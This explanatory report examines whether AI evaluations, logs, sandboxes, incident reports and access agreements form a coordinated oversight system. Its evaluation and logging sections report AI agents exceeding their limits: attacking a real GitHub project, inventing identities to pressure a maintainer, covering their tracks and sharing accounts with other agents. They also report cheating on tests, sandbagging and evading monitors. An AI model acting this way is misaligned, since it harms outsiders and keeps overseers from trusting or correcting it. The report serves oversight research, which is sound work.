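# Whether AI incident reporting, logging and sandboxing form a coordinated oversight system

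## What are the five tools, and what would make them one system?

AI oversight is the work of checking what advanced AI systems can do, noticing when they go wrong and acting on what comes to light. The companies that build the systems do part of this work and governments do part of it. Both rely on five main tools: evaluations, logs, sandboxes, incident reports and model access agreements. Most of these are older than modern AI. Engineers kept logs and built sandboxes for ordinary software, and aviation has run on incident reports for decades. Whether they add up to a system for AI became an urgent question in July 2026, when AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. (An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools, such as a browser or a command line.)

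### The five tools

Suppose an online shop wants an AI agent to handle refunds. The agent reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and sends money back.

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do, before or after release. The shop might give the agent 200 invented complaints, forty of them fraudulent, and count how many of those it pays. Evaluations of the most advanced models work the same way but set harder tasks, such as breaking into a secured network.

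A log is an automatic, time-stamped record of what an AI system received, produced and did. The shop's log would show that a message arrived at 14:02, the agent opened the payment system at 14:03 and 80 euros left the account a few seconds later. Someone could later use the log to investigate why a customer was paid twice.

A technical sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to stop a system under test from affecting anything outside it. For the shop, that would be a copy of the payment system that moves no real money.

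"Sandbox" also has a second, unrelated meaning. A regulatory sandbox is a legal arrangement in which a company develops or tests a product under a regulator's supervision for a limited time. If the shop lets its agent serve 500 real customers for six months while the consumer regulator watches, it is in a regulatory sandbox, and the agent is handling real money. A product can be in either kind of sandbox without being in the other. American writing on AI security mostly uses the word in the technical sense. For example, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) uses it for the environments in which developers test models. The EU's AI Act uses it in the legal sense.

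An incident report is an account of an incident that someone sends to an authority, usually after the event and by a deadline. If the agent pays 40,000 euros to strangers overnight and the shop has three days to tell the regulator, the shop's letter is an incident report.

The last tool, the model access agreement, applies to the developer from which the shop probably rents the model inside its agent. Under such an agreement, the developer lets a government body or other outsider test the model, often before release. A typical agreement would give a government laboratory two weeks to test the model before it goes on sale.

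### Who uses them

Developers are involved in all five. Firms that deploy AI, like the shop, see the system in daily use and may be the first to notice a fault. CISA (2026), the US civilian cyber-defence agency, issued joint guidance for such firms in May with agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK on how to adopt AI agents carefully. Outside evaluators, which include companies and non-profits, test models they did not build. Their role may grow because leading developers agreed at the White House in September 2026 to work with independent auditors, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

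Three public bodies matter most. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the makers of general-purpose models under the AI Act, which is binding law. In the US, CAISSI is a testing centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the national standards agency. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says that the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of national security risks, chiefly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The centre also assesses foreign models, including GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Anyone can download that model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), so a tester needs no access agreement.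 NIST also lists among the centre's tasks guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. This is an unusual duty for a testing laboratory, and it would be relevant if several countries ever had to act together on one failure.

CAISSI is the third name of the US centre that began as the AI Safety Institute. NIST (2025) presented the plan to turn the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Under its first name, the centre ran a joint pre-release test with its British counterpart, according to NIST. The third name came with a change in vocabulary across the US government, which readers of American documents from late 2026 need to know about.

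On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". The stated reason is that the old term understates what the technology can do. The full text, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new term the same meaning that US law already gives to artificial intelligence, so it covers ordinary spam filters as well as the most capable models. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) points out that this is likely to cause confusion, because researchers reserve "superintelligence" for AI that outdoes humans at every conceivable task, which is not what the agencies are describing.

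US documents will use both "AI" and "super intelligence" (SI) for some time. Agencies do not have to revise older regulations and contracts, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new statutory definition. Trump has since said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates listed companies, will make the new term mandatory, though The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) found no details of how. For understanding the oversight tools, "SI" in a US document means AI, and CAISI and CAISSI are the same office.

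### Incidents and near misses

An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or breaks a limit that people have set for it, though each law defines the term differently. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. For example, the shop's agent tries to send 40,000 euros to strangers, but the bank's daily limit blocks the transfer.

The US government added a narrower category, the control incident, in October 2026. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices from NIST, NSA and CISA, defines it as a significant uninstructed action by an AI agent that compromises the limits on its task or human oversight of it. The action doesn't have to harm an outsider. If the refund agent reaches its spending cap, finds an administrator's password and raises the cap, that could be a control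 incident even if every refund it then pays is correct.

The word "uninstructed" considerably narrows what counts as a control incident. If a fraudster hides a command in a complaint and the agent obeys it, the agent has acted on an adversary's instruction, so under the guidance the event is not primarily a control incident, though it may well be a cybersecurity incident. NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish the two by the source of a control incident, which is the AI, and the target of a cybersecurity incident, which is a computer system or its information. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's network without direction from anyone. An agent that makes unauthorised payments or moves machinery in unauthorised ways may cause a control incident without a cybersecurity incident.

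"Significant" is harder to define. The guidance calls for each organisation to set its own criteria and severity scores for incidents and near misses, and lists severity scoring as an area for future work. Two companies could therefore classify the same event differently in good faith.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

Incident response is the work of containing an incident, limiting the harm and recovering from it. It is easy to run together with incident reporting, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a brief in May 2026 to pull them apart. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes both from a third activity, information sharing, along these lines:

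| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight by an authority | Containment and repair |
| Timing | Ongoing | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified the incident |
| Direction | Many ways | One way, usually from company to authority | Depends on the case |
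| Main actors | Companies, researchers, governments | Regulators and oversight bodies | The developer's own teams and the affected parties |

In the shop's case, sharing means that the model's developer warns rival developers about a phrase that tricks agents into paying. Reporting means that the shop writes to the regulator about the missing 40,000 euros. Response means that the shop's staff cut the agent off from the bank and try to get the money back. The direction of response is the least settled entry. In slides of the same title for a NIST workshop two days later, the Frontier Model Forum described it as two-way or multi-way.

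The brief's main argument is that a channel built for one of these purposes serves the others badly. Companies share information when they trust the channel, and they will share less if what they say can create a legal duty to report. Reporting needs a clear trigger, and one that is too broad produces so many reports that the serious ones get lost. Many near misses will fall below any sensible trigger, so the Forum would leave them to voluntary sharing. The October guidance also asks companies to share information about near misses voluntarily, with CAISSI and an NSA centre, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

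The Forum's recommendations call for some caution because its members are the companies that a reporting law would bind, and several of the recommendations (narrow definitions, longer deadlines, a say for the reporting companies in drafting) would reduce the burden on them. They may still be good recommendations, and the three-way distinction does not depend on them. The most useful implication of that distinction, for companies and governments alike, is that an authority that can receive reports cannot necessarily act on them. Response is not one of the five tools. People can use the tools to learn that something has gone wrong, and a sandbox may keep the problem from spreading, but someone still has to fix it.

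### Six tests for a system

An office building may have a smoke detector, a log of every alarm and a fire brigade nearby. Even if all three work, the building can still burn down if nobody hears the detector, reads the log or calls the brigade. To work as fire protection, they need connections and duties between them. The same should hold for AI oversight, and six tests can show whether it does. The tests are this report's own, not the standard of any law or agency.

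*Coverage* means that every serious failure falls under someone's duty. A failure that nobody has a duty to look for is found only by luck. These duties can also leave out the people a failure harms. Parnes (2026), in the opinion article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the October guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The guidance does ask companies to coordinate with affected parties and to open a channel for their reports. But it is written mainly for organisations that train or test agents, not for the owner of a network that somebody else's agent has entered.

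The second test is *shared definitions*. If the caretaker logs "smoke" and the brigade counts only "fires", nobody can tell whether the building is getting safer, and an event that each thinks belongs in the other's records may go unrecorded. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, Elham Tabassi, a former chief AI adviser at NIST, called for standardised definitions of incidents and accidents (Business Standard, 2026). She thought that flexible standards could serve several legal regimes at once, so countries could meet this test without a single worldwide law, as long as an incident in one country's records is recognisable in another's.

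*Linkage* means that findings from one tool reach the people using the others. Discovering a dangerous skill in an evaluation ought to change how strong the next sandbox is, and an investigator who reads an incident report ought to be able to read the log behind it. Otherwise each tool's users repeat others' work or miss what others know.

*Authority* means that someone can make decisions and compel others to follow them. Firefighters, for example, may break down a locked door. Without a comparable power, the response to an AI failure depends on the consent of the company whose system failed, and that company may have reasons to keep the system running.

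The system passes the test of *speed* if the whole chain, from first sign to effective action, runs faster than the harm. The Frontier Model Forum worries that a deadline that presumes a finished analysis of causes will yield rushed and unreliable reports. Reporting can be both fast and reliable if the first report can be short, just as a caller to the fire brigade gives the address and leaves the cause to the investigators.

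The last is *feedback*, which means using lessons from failures to change the tests and the rules. After a bad fire, inspectors find out why it spread and the building code changes. AI needs this even more than most fields do because, according to Tabassi, most of the incidents worth worrying about "cannot be reliably predicted before deployment". If she is right, evaluators can learn what to test for only from what has already gone wrong. At the same summit, Marko Grobelnik, Slovenia's digital champion at the European Commission, complained that current incident monitoring doesn't capture causality. Incident counts can show that deepfakes surge before elections, to use his example, but without causes they give engineers little to fix.

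Strength on one test does not make up for failure on another. An authority with full legal powers cannot act on an incident it never hears about because nobody had to report it, and an immediate alert does little good if the office receiving it can only give advice. Partial success still helps. A working smoke detector makes a building safer even if the fire brigade is slow, because the people inside can get out.

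## What can evaluations tell an overseer, and what do they miss?

Evaluations are the only one of the five tools that people can use before a model has done any damage. How much an overseer learns from an evaluation depends on choices the evaluators make at each step. AISI's hardest hacking test, whose results it published in December 2026, illustrates these choices.

### From a risk to a decision

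An evaluator chooses a risk, then builds tasks that stand in for it. AISI tested whether a model could break into a well-defended company network with nobody guiding it. It built a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks, and named it Zero Energy. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes it as the network of a fictional research company, with no deliberately planted way in. The model began on a machine connected to this network, without login credentials, and had to obtain the scrambled password of an administrator in the research division.

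Evaluators next try to draw out the model's best performance, which is called elicitation. A model that fails a task may lack the skill, or it may have lacked time or tools, or refused to try. Evaluators therefore switch off the filters that normally block hacking and give the model a large amount of computing power. AISI has found that raising the usual computing limits changes both the measured capability and how fast the best models appear to improve. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model needed about 15 hours in a typical run of Zero Energy and 5 hours 18 minutes in its fastest. If AISI had stopped every run at five hours, it would have recorded only failures for this model.

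A run counted as a success if the model obtained the password. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, excluding one run that an infrastructure fault cut short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

Someone then compares the score with a threshold, a level of capability at which a company or government has said it will act. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model reaches the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking if it can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

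Zero Energy is some evidence that a model fits this description, but the test conditions match it only loosely. It is one small network with no human defenders. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects passwords, and a configuration error let the models start further inside the network than AISI intended. But AISI treats the results as a minimum, because a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human helper could all improve them. With evidence like this, the final decision to release the model, hold it back or add safeguards takes judgement, even when the model scores 12 out of 12.

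### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Zero Energy tests capability, meaning what a model can do when it tries. Other evaluations test behaviour, meaning what a model tends to do unprompted. An evaluator could test the capability of the online shop's refund agent by telling it to find the administrator's password and seeing whether it succeeds. To test behaviour, the evaluator could give the agent a refund above its spending cap and see whether it looks for the password without being told to. One genuine success is enough to prove a capability. When testing behaviour, the frequency and conditions matter, because a model that respects its limits on easy work may not respect them when it gets stuck.

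Before GPT-6 Astra's public release in September 2026, AISI tested whether it and two older OpenAI models would attack software outside the scope of a simulated security exercise. It looked for supply-chain attacks, in which the attacker hides harmful code in software that other people will install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, GPT-6 Astra still carried out such attacks occasionally. It often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated that as permission.

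On these figures, GPT-6 Astra is the worst behaved of the three. OpenAI, however, judged it better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, based partly on a simulation built from its own staff's coding tasks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour in 54,218 simulated tasks, compared with 73 for Sol.

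Both findings could be right. OpenAI's simulation drew on everyday programming work, while AISI put the model in a hacking exercise with its cyber classifiers (filters that detect and block hacking) switched off. A behaviour score describes how a model behaves in a particular situation, so an overseer who had seen only one of these results would have ranked the models wrongly for the other situation.

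### AISI's test of July 2026

Two months earlier, AISI had learned something about how AI agents behave from a test it had designed to measure their capability. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its staff ran seven models, 122 runs in all, to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. Each agent had to solve a hacking challenge inside the simulated network. AISI left live internet access on so the agents could download tools as a human attacker would, and it switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. It used virtual machines to keep the agents away from its other systems.

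On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff soon found that an agent had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. Within an hour of the alert, they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. They then reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them, dating from 25 July onwards. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

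In the most serious sequence, the Mythos 5 agent looked up the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, because of alert humans rather than any technical barrier.

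Willison (2026), who writes a blog on software and AI, found the outcome "entirely unsurprising" given open internet access and disabled classifiers. The set-up does explain much of what happened. AISI had not told the agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people, and in a number of runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe the task had no solution within its limits. But the prompt did identify the networks in scope and several systems that were out of scope, according to OpenAI, and some agents strayed even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. So the set-up explains how the agents could reach outsiders better than it explains why they tried to deceive them.

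A later experiment also suggests that the model was the cause. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic repeatedly restarted the run from a particular point with different models as the agent. Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of its replays, while three other models did so in 0% to 13% of theirs.

### How to read the failure rates

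Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%, but AISI would probably get a somewhat different figure if it repeated the whole exercise. The 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate, calculated by the Wilson method, is about 4.5% to 14.4%. The real uncertainty is larger, because the calculation assumes that the runs were independent, and some agents picked up what earlier ones had left behind.

The average also mixes models that behaved very differently. AISI's counts allow this breakdown:

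| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| The other five together | 44 | 0 | 0% | up to about 7% |

The last row needs a different calculation, the rule of three. If a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of runs, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after *n* clean runs an evaluator can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. For 44 runs the limit is 6.8%. If the five models shared those runs roughly equally, each had about nine, and nine clean runs are compatible with a true rate of nearly 30%.

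Strong assurances are expensive. To support the claim that a model misbehaves in fewer than one run in a thousand, an evaluator needs about 3,000 runs without misbehavior. The median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run in Zero Energy was $168, so 3,000 runs at that price would cost about half a million dollars for one kind of task.

Anthropic published a figure that seems far more reassuring. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records for similar events. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems in six of 141,006 evaluation runs, affecting three organisations. That is about one run in 23,500, or 0.004%. AISI's rate is roughly 1,900 times higher.

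The 1,900-fold difference between AISI's and Anthropic's figures doesn't measure how dangerous their agents were or how carefully they test, because the two organisations examined different kinds of runs and counted different events. All of AISI's runs had internet access. Anthropic searched runs in which Claude *could* have obtained access, and most of its cyber evaluations run in environments with no connection, where even a reckless model can't attack an outsider unless it first escapes. Anthropic also counted only successful break-ins, whereas AISI counted attempts, nearly all of which failed. Anthropic had also wrongly told its models that they had no internet access, so they had some reason to think real computers were part of the test.

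In September Anthropic disclosed that its search had missed some transcripts, the written records of runs. These contained a fourth incident, which raised the count from six runs to seven. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from ordinary training and non-hacking tests, and found no further cases as serious. The models were the same, but the larger pool lowered the apparent rate almost 3,000-fold, to about one in 69 million.

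None of these figures is a failure rate for AI products on sale. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* gives this warning about AISI's 10 in 122. An overseer who receives such a figure needs to know what the evaluators counted, how many runs could have produced the failure, and how thoroughly anyone looked for it.

### Tests that models recognise, cheat on or outgrow

AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its GPT-6 Astra result, because the model may have noticed that its surroundings were artificial and acted differently. A model that detects a test may behave better than it otherwise would, but it may also do harmful things because it expects nobody to get hurt.

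Anthropic built a simulated copy of the conditions behind one of its incidents. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%, always after stating that their environment was simulated. Because they were correct, it is hard to know what they would do on a real network. Disguising a test environment better is difficult. In April 2026 AISI put an open-source agent in a sandbox and took steps to hide where it was, but the agent still identified the institute by name.

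Researchers can also tell the model that its target is real. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* describes how AISI did this in a follow-up to its July incident. AISI repeatedly edited the summary Mythos 5 was working from to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the rate of attacks did not fall. The model often agreed that an attack would be harmful and went ahead anyway, or wrongly concluded that the target was simulated. Anthropic, studying another incident, found that Mythos 5 did stop, but only when the evidence was unambiguous. A model's statement that it thinks it is in a test is therefore poor evidence of how it would act outside one.

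Capability tests have a related weakness, which is that a model can deliberately underperform, or sandbag. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to sandbag without being detected, the model succeeded. OpenAI has not reported that the model sandbags without being told to, but the result means that monitoring might not catch a future model that did.

Cheating distorts scores in a more ordinary way. AISI found it in all five leading models it checked during hacking tests. According to The Decoder, the share of runs with shortcuts or forbidden actions ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, has also found cheating in its hardest tasks. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes a METR case in which a model that was supposed to update a web app produced a screenshot of a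 fake version instead.

The evaluator has to decide how to treat runs in which the model cheats, and the choice can change the score considerably. In a hypothetical set of 100 runs with 50 honest successes, 14 successes by cheating and 36 failures, the model scores 64% if cheating counts as success, 50% if it counts as failure and 58% if the evaluator discards the runs with cheating. None of the three is plainly correct, because a model that cheats may still demonstrate a skill that a criminal could use.

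Tests also become too easy as models improve. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, and two did. Once a model succeeds every time, its results differ from a much stronger model's only in time and cost. One remedy is to grade the tasks by difficulty. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that builds and runs security tests for AI developers, reports that success on its easy challenges rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra, and on its medium ones from 15% to 30%, which leaves room to measure the next model. But evaluators have to keep writing harder tasks, and Zero Energy took AISI five months. Cheating may be a further difficulty, since METR saw models cheat routinely on the hardest tasks, which are the ones evaluators need most for the strongest models.

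The hardest failures to catch are those that nobody thought to test for. Anthropic has admitted that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour as serious as Mythos 5's. It had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope, but has since added one. With an earlier model, Mythos Preview, Anthropic held a 24-hour review before wider use inside the company, and the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored internal use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* concludes that oversight should rely less on pre-release tests and more on gradual release with live monitoring. The evidence from 2026 supports that view, although monitoring finds a problem only once the model is in use.

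### What follows from a bad result

When a model crosses a threshold, the consequences mostly depend on the developer's own policy. Once OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra might reach its Critical level, its Preparedness Framework required safeguards even for use inside the company. OpenAI encrypted the model's files, monitored every task in which the model used tools, and added a behavioural test that the model had to pass before staff could use it. It paused work that didn't meet these conditions. On 3 September it released the model with stronger protections against misuse. OpenAI wrote the threshold, judged whether the model met it, chose the safeguards and decided they were good enough.

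Governments have done less with test results. After Zero Energy, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to take old systems offline and to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date. This is sensible advice for potential victims, but it doesn't restrict the model. Governments can act forcefully. In June 2026 the US government put export controls on Mythos 5 and a sister model on national security grounds, and Anthropic had to suspend access until the government lifted them later that month. But governments mostly lack rules, known in advance, that link a given result to a given consequence. A bad result may not even reach a regulator. Arnold and Llerena point out that the reporting laws of California, New York and Illinois cover a model deceiving its developer only when this happens outside tests designed to provoke it.

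There are good reasons to leave the consequences to developers, who know their models best and can change a safeguard in days. Evaluations are also an unreliable basis for law. AISI and OpenAI ranked the same two models in opposite orders within a month, and a statute that treated Zero Energy as a test current models could not pass would already be obsolete. Badly drafted duties can also make testing worse. Arnold and Llerena note that if a company has to report only what its risk assessments uncover, and no rule says how thorough those must be, it has an incentive to do fewer assessments or make them less rigorous.

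The case against starts with the developer's financial stake in the result. A company that has spent heavily on a model loses money by holding it back, while much of the harm from a wrong decision would fall on outsiders. OpenAI faced this trade-off when it released GPT-6 Astra. It disclosed that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, and it alone decided that this was acceptable. Voluntary disclosure also puts more open companies at a disadvantage because, as Arnold and Llerena observe, they attract more scrutiny than companies that keep quiet.

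Today's tests are too weak to justify writing a pass mark into law, but their weakness does little to justify letting developers decide alone. A law could require a minimum standard of testing and give an authority the results without setting a pass mark. Arnold and Llerena propose minimum requirements for risk assessments for this reason. They would also let companies combine and anonymise their reports, so that a firm that searches hard for problems is not punished for finding them.

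## What do AI logs record, and who can read them?

To monitor a model in use or work out afterwards what it did, an overseer has to start with logs. One company may record only payments while another records every word its agent read and wrote, so the claim that a company "keeps logs" means little until someone checks what they contain.

### What a useful log contains

Suppose the online shop's refund agent has sent 800 euros to a customer who had paid only 80. To find out why, an investigator needs the prompts (the instructions and messages the agent received) and the outputs it wrote. The log should also include each tool call, which is a request the agent sent to a tool such as the payment system, and the tool's response. Every entry needs a time, and the machines' clocks have to agree, so that the investigator can tell whether the agent read a suspicious message before or after it sent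 the money.

The log should also record refused actions. If the agent tried six times to raise its own spending cap and the payment system blocked every attempt, no money moved, but those attempts may be the best warning the shop will get. The log should identify the credential (the account or key) behind each action, so that investigators can see if the agent paid from an administrator's account it shouldn't have been able to use. It should leave out the password, which a thief could use. It should also record the exact version of the model, since a developer may replace the model between the incident and the investigation.

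These records usually sit in several places:

| Level | What it could record about the overpayment | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The text the model received and wrote | Whether the payment went through |
| Harness (the software that connects the model to its tools) | Tool calls, approvals and refusals | Actions by a program the agent started elsewhere |
| Host machine | Programs started and files changed | The reason for any of it |
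| Network | Connections to outside addresses | Most of the content, which encryption hides |
| Systems the agent touches, such as the bank | The account used, the amount and the time | What the agent had read beforehand |

The joint US guidance of October 2026 lists the first four levels as places to monitor. Parnes, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, objects that this leaves out identity, meaning the accounts, keys and access grants an agent uses to act on other people's systems. The bank's log is valuable because the agent doesn't write it. Agents have weakened their own monitors, so Parnes advises companies to keep such records out of an agent's reach and to check what the agent reports about itself. Mitiga sells security services, but the advice is also good for companies that don't buy them.

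### How a hash chain exposes a changed entry

An outsider can trust a log only if there is some way to tell whether anyone has altered it, such as a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a fingerprint, a fixed-length number that changes completely if a single character of the text changes. In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's fingerprint from both the entry and the previous entry's fingerprint.

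A toy version is simple enough to check by hand. Multiply the previous fingerprint by 3, add the time (as a four-digit number) and the amount, and keep the last three digits:

| Time | Refund | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02 | €80 | 3 × 0 + 1402 + 80 = 1482 | 482 |
| 14:09 | €800 | 3 × 482 + 1409 + 800 = 3655 | 655 |
| 14:15 | €45 | 3 × 655 + 1415 + 45 = 3425 | 425 |

If an employee changes the 800 to 80 to hide the mistake, the correct fingerprint for the 14:09 entry becomes 935. The log still has 655, so anyone who repeats the sum will notice. If the employee also changes the 655 to 935, the 14:15 entry's fingerprint will be wrong, because it should now be 265.

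An employee could change that one too, making the whole chain consistent again. The shop can prevent this by regularly sending the latest fingerprint to an outsider, such as an auditor. An auditor who received 425 that afternoon will not accept a log that ends in 265. The toy example has only a thousand possible fingerprints, so a forger could quickly find an entry that matches an old one. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has so many possible fingerprints that nobody knows a practical way to do this.

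A hash chain can show that a log is unchanged, but not that it was complete or accurate to begin with. If the agent made another payment at 14:12 through a route the logging software didn't cover, the chain of fingerprints would still run 482, 655, 425 and pass every check. The investigator would find the payment only by comparing the log with the bank's.

### Why replaying an incident may not reproduce it

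Engineers can often reproduce a failure in ordinary software by running the program again with the same input. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different actions. Even when engineers make the random choices repeatable, small rounding differences between computers can change one word and then everything that follows. A customer may also have deleted the original message, or the developer may have updated the model.

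In NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026), the programme for a workshop on AI incidents, Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity argues that investigations fail without a "reproducibility envelope" captured before the incident. For the refund agent, this would presumably mean saving the model version, settings, instructions and copies of everything the agent read. The shop has to save these before it knows anything will go wrong.

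Even with a good envelope, an investigator can only estimate how often an agent misbehaves, not reproduce exactly what happened. In about one in six of Anthropic's replays of the GitHub attack, Mythos 5 did not begin the attack again. Rarer behaviour is much harder to catch. If an agent misbehaves in 3% of replays, there is a 74% chance that ten replays will all look clean. Clean replays therefore don't refute a log that shows the agent misbehaving.

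### Written reasoning as a record

Many models write out their reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought, before they act. This reasoning can be the most informative part of a log because it may show a plan before the agent carries it out. If the refund agent writes "the cap blocks this, so I'll look for the administrator's password", a monitor can stop the agent before it finds the password.

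A model's chain of thought can leave things out, however, and is not a direct record of what happens inside the model. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called chains of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to watch AI agents. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

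OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra can control what it writes in its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed it to carry out certain sabotage tasks undetected, it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors. OpenAI found no sign that the model conceals reasoning in seemingly unrelated text, and infers that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. OpenAI stresses that most of the evidence comes from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring.

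Lower monitorability mainly makes a clean record less reassuring. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one run in ten involves a harmful plan, that the reasoning reveals such a plan 80% of the time, and that harmless runs never look suspicious. A run whose reasoning looks clean then has about a 2% chance of hiding a harmful plan. If the reasoning reveals the plan only 40% of the time, that chance rises to about 6%. An openly stated plan to steal a password is as alarming as before, but the model states such plans less often.

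The problem may grow as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which allow this by passing a model's work through the same layers several times. The safety experts Fortune consulted worried less about Astra than about other companies following OpenAI and going further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting non-profit AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

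### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act sets binding rules on logs only for high-risk systems. These are mainly systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. The shop's refund agent would probably be in neither group.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks or substantial modifications, to monitoring after sale, or to the user's own monitoring. The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.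 For other high-risk systems, the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) must work out which events are relevant. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* recommends keeping version numbers for the training data and logging each use of the model, to trace the inputs behind unwanted behaviour. Article 12 does not mention tool calls or written reasoning.

Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Both duties cover only logs under the company's control. The six-month minimum is useful given Parnes's warning that companies typically keep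 such records for 90 days, and that the victims of some 2026 incidents took almost that long to learn of them.

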